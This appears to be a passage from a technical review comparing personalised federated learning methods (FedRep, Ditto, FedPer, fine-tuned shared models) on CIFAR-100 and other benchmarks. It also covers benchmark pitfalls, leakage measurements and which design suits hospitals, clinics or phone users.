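The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *PFLlib* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods with the default setup of 20 parties. *Personalized Federated Learning via Gaussian Generative Modeling* (Hu and Ma, 2026) used 100 parties, 30 of which took part in each round.

Both drew each party's share of every class at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Lowering its parameter makes the shares more uneven. At 0.1, most of a party's photographs are in a few classes, while at 0.5 the mixture is more balanced.

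| Method | 20 parties, 10 classes each | 20 parties, Dirichlet 0.1 | 100 parties, Dirichlet 0.1 | 100 parties, Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | – | – | 36.6 | 15.1 |
| One shared model | 26.0 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| Shared model, fine-tuned | – | – | 49.5 | 30.1 |
| Per-FedAvg | 56.8 | 44.3 | – | – |
| pFedMe | 58.2 | 47.3 | 43.7 | 24.7 |
| Ditto | 67.2 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 30.1 |
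| APFL | 64.3 | 46.7 | – | – |
| FedRoD | 62.3 | 50.9 | – | – |
| FedPer | 63.5 | 49.6 | 39.2 | 16.8 |
| FedRep | 67.6 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 17.6 |
| FedBABU | 66.9 | 55.0 | 43.4 | 26.1 |

With 20 parties, FedRep was about level with Ditto. With 100 parties, plain fine-tuning beat FedPer and FedRep by at least ten points. In the last column, both were less accurate than the shared model without personalisation. Fine-tuning also beat them on handwritten characters with 1,000 parties. The gap was smallest on photographs in ten classes at Dirichlet 0.1, where fine-tuning reached 89.46% and FedPer 89.43%.

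Other recent results also favour fine-tuning. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) reports that, in its CIFAR-100 tests, a fine-tuned shared model outperformed every method that personalises during training. That model used a specially designed loss, so the result does not apply directly to ordinary FedAvg. Yang and colleagues found that FedRep beat an ordinary shared model only when the parties' data differed extremely. They attribute this to the fully private classifier, which fails to use what the parties have in common.

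The results for 20 and 100 parties probably differ mainly because of how much data each party has. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *GPFL* by dividing CIFAR-100 among more and more parties at Dirichlet 0.1. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each party had less on average as the number of parties grew. Comparing methods within a row is therefore fairer than comparing them between rows.

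| Parties | Average images per party | One shared model | Ditto | FedPer | FedRep | FedRoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 31.9 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 600 | 32.0 | 52.9 | 40.4 | 44.6 | 46.7 |
| 500 | 120 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

FedRep matched Ditto with 20 parties but was eight points behind with 100. With 500 parties, most methods were barely better than a single shared model. FedRoD did best of the methods shown, perhaps because its private head only has to correct a head that everyone trained. Differences of a few points may not mean much here, since the *GPFL* paper gives Ditto's accuracy for 50 parties as 54.2% in one table and 50.6% in another, with apparently identical settings.

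Private heads do better when each party has plenty of data and there are many classes. In *PFLlib*, with 20 parties and photographs in 200 classes at Dirichlet 0.1, FedRep reached 37.3% and Ditto 32.2%. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* divided the same photographs more evenly among ten parties, and FedRep again led Ditto, by 27.2% to 23.5%. Neither benchmark included a fine-tuned shared model, so these results do not show that the split would have beaten one. With 100 parties and the same photographs, Hu and Ma found that fine-tuning reached 41.2% and FedRep 26.1%.

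Private heads also work well when parties miss rounds. In the *GPFL* tests with 50 parties, Zhang and colleagues varied the share taking part between 10% and 100% from round to round. FedPer and FedRep, which use private heads, lost 0.2 and 0.8 points, while Ditto lost 2.3 and pFedMe 6.7.

The split compares less well on data from real people and hospitals. On sensor recordings of 30 people doing the same six activities, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 87.2% for one shared model, 91.5% for Ditto, 80.4% for FedRep and 75.6% for FedPer. On skin images from six medical centres, FedFew's developers measured 65.4% for training alone, 64.4% for FedRep and 69.5% for Ditto. FedRep did raise accuracy at the worst-served centre from 41.1% to 48.0%, but Ditto raised it to 52.2%.

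The results for clustering depend heavily on the method. With 20 parties on CIFAR-100 at Dirichlet 0.5, IFCA reached 29.8%, slightly below a single shared model at 31.1%. FedFew reached 53.7% with three models. Its developers prove that, for $P$ parties, the average excess loss is at most

$$\frac{P-K}{P}\,\Delta + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Kd}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest loss that any party would suffer by using another's ideal model, $d$ measures the model's complexity and $n$ is the average number of records per party. With 20 parties and three models, the first term is still 85% of $\Delta$, so the guarantee is much weaker than the measured result.

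Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *pFL-Bench* that no method performed best on every dataset. On handwriting from 200 people, Ditto reached 88.4% accuracy, a fine-tuned shared model 86.4% and clustering 83.8%. Clustering rose to 87.8% once each party fine-tuned its group's model. On film-review sentiment, Ditto reached only 52.0%, compared with 74.9% for the shared model, possibly because Ditto's penalty does not suit a complex language model.

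### How the test changes the ranking

Personalisation looks especially good in tests where each party has only a few classes. If a party's data contains only cats and dogs, its private head soon learns to exclude the other classes, while a shared model has to choose among all of them. Much of the private head's advantage can come from excluding classes the party doesn't have, rather than from recognising the ones it does have better.

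A shared model can use the same knowledge without any private weights. Let $q_p(c)$ be the share of class $c$ among party $p$'s records and $q(c)$ its share among all records. If pictures of a given class look alike at every party, Bayes' rule gives the party's corrected probabilities as

$$p_p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x)\,\frac{q_p(c)}{q(c)} .$$

Suppose a shared model trained on equal numbers of three classes gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for truck, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for dog. A party with equal numbers of cats and dogs and no trucks can correct these to 0 for truck, 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, which changes the prediction from truck to cat without further training. A benchmark that includes this correction can show how much private weights add beyond it.

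Very easy tasks can't show which method is better, because all the methods score nearly the same. When each party had two of ten kinds of clothing to distinguish, every personalised method in *PFLlib* scored between 99.2% and 99.9%.

The amount of local training also affects the comparison. Khan compared FedPer with ORDERS, a variant that adds a private adapter and gives larger trunk updates more weight. With 50 parties and two classes each, ORDERS led by 1.49 points, but the lead fell to 0.32 points after both methods had two more passes of local fine-tuning. On tweets from 100 users, ORDERS classified the sentiment correctly 74.7% of the time. Always guessing each user's most common label would have been correct 74.0% of the time, so the accuracy of ORDERS alone is not good evidence of successful personalisation.

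Averages can hide which parties benefit. In Chen and colleagues' film-review test, fine-tuning a shared model trained with FedProx gave an average accuracy of 79.9% when parties were weighted by number of records, the best score of any federated method. When all parties were weighted equally, its average fell to 58.7%, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary shared model.

Results for newcomers can also reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues kept a fifth of the handwriting parties out of training and tested the methods on them afterwards. A fine-tuned shared model scored 84.9%, while Ditto scored 2.2%, mainly because its published method has no step for giving a newcomer a private model. Fine-tuning the newcomers' models raised Ditto to 57.0%. Anyone who expects parties to join late needs to plan for this step.

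The comparison also depends on which training round is used. In *GPFL*, Zhang and colleagues report each method's best average accuracy during training, although the accuracy of several methods fell after its peak in their product-review test. A real consortium could not choose a round from test results. Khan avoids this problem by always testing the final round.

The top scores also need some caution, because the PFLlib project page says that three of its developers' own methods lead its ranking. More fundamentally, most of these tests give all parties the same set of possible labels, so they leave out the case where private heads are most useful. *A Benchmark for Federated Hetero-Task Learning* (2022) addresses this limitation by giving the parties different tasks, including classification, regression and text generation.

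### Direct comparisons of leakage

*GPFL* contains one of the few direct comparisons of what these designs leak. Zhang and colleagues attacked the designs with a version of Zhu and colleagues' search-based method. For trunk updates, the attacker also searched for a target for the trunk's output, so it did not need the private head.

| Method | Attack on the trunk update | Attack on the whole shared model's update |
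|---|---|---|
| FedPer | 7.94 dB | – |
| FedRep | 7.73 dB | – |
| One shared model | 6.92 dB | 7.30 dB |
| FedRoD | 6.82 dB | 7.48 dB |

Higher values mean closer reconstructions. By this measure, FedPer's trunk leaked slightly more than an entire ordinary shared model. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a model protects each party better when it contains more information common to all parties.

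The scores are too low to support that conclusion. They correspond to a typical pixel error of about 40% to 46% of the full brightness range. A plain mid-grey picture, containing no information about the party's data, would always score at least 6.0 decibels and probably around 11 on ordinary photographs. The attack therefore failed against every method, and the small differences in score do not show which method would leak more to a successful attack.

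Zhang and colleagues have built the same type of attack into PFLlib, so more comparisons should be easy to run. These comparisons would be more informative with single records, stronger attacks and parties whose data go directly into a fully connected layer.

Some methods send prototypes, which are the average features of a party's records in each class. In *FedPKDA*, Zeng, Tu and colleagues regard these averages as hard to turn back into records and add random noise for further protection. Yang and colleagues argue that uploading prototypes and class sizes makes leaks more likely. Which view is right may depend on how many records go into each average. An average over 1,000 records reveals little about any one of them, but if a party has only one record in a class, the prototype is that record's features.

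The noise also does not hide which classes a party has if the party sends prototypes only for those classes. In FedPKDA's published algorithm, the parties add noise to the prototypes but not to the shared weights they send.

The number of weights a party shares is a poor guide to its privacy. In prediction exchange, parties share no weights, but the membership attacks by Krüger and colleagues needed only predictions. Khan similarly notes that keeping layers local in ORDERS does not provide differential privacy or stop anyone from drawing inferences from the updates.

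### Which design suits which case?

A common trunk with private heads best suits two hospitals that take the same kind of X-ray but have labelled different diseases. If they share a few tasks and are willing to disclose which ones, they can add a joint head for those tasks, like MELLODDY's catalogue head.

Suppose six clinics diagnose the same skin conditions but have different cameras and patients. They should start with one shared model and fine-tune it, fitting the last layer before the rest. If they have enough memory for two models, Ditto is also worth testing, since it did better than private heads on this kind of data. Private normalisation layers can help with the differences between cameras.

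In the last case, thousands of phone users each have a few dozen records with the same possible labels. One shared model should be the default, with a small private correction like FedRoD's if users have very different mixtures of classes. Each phone can keep the correction only if it improves predictions on records held back from training. If labels mean different things to different users, as with personal ratings of photographs, each user still needs a private head, but it should have as few weights as possible.
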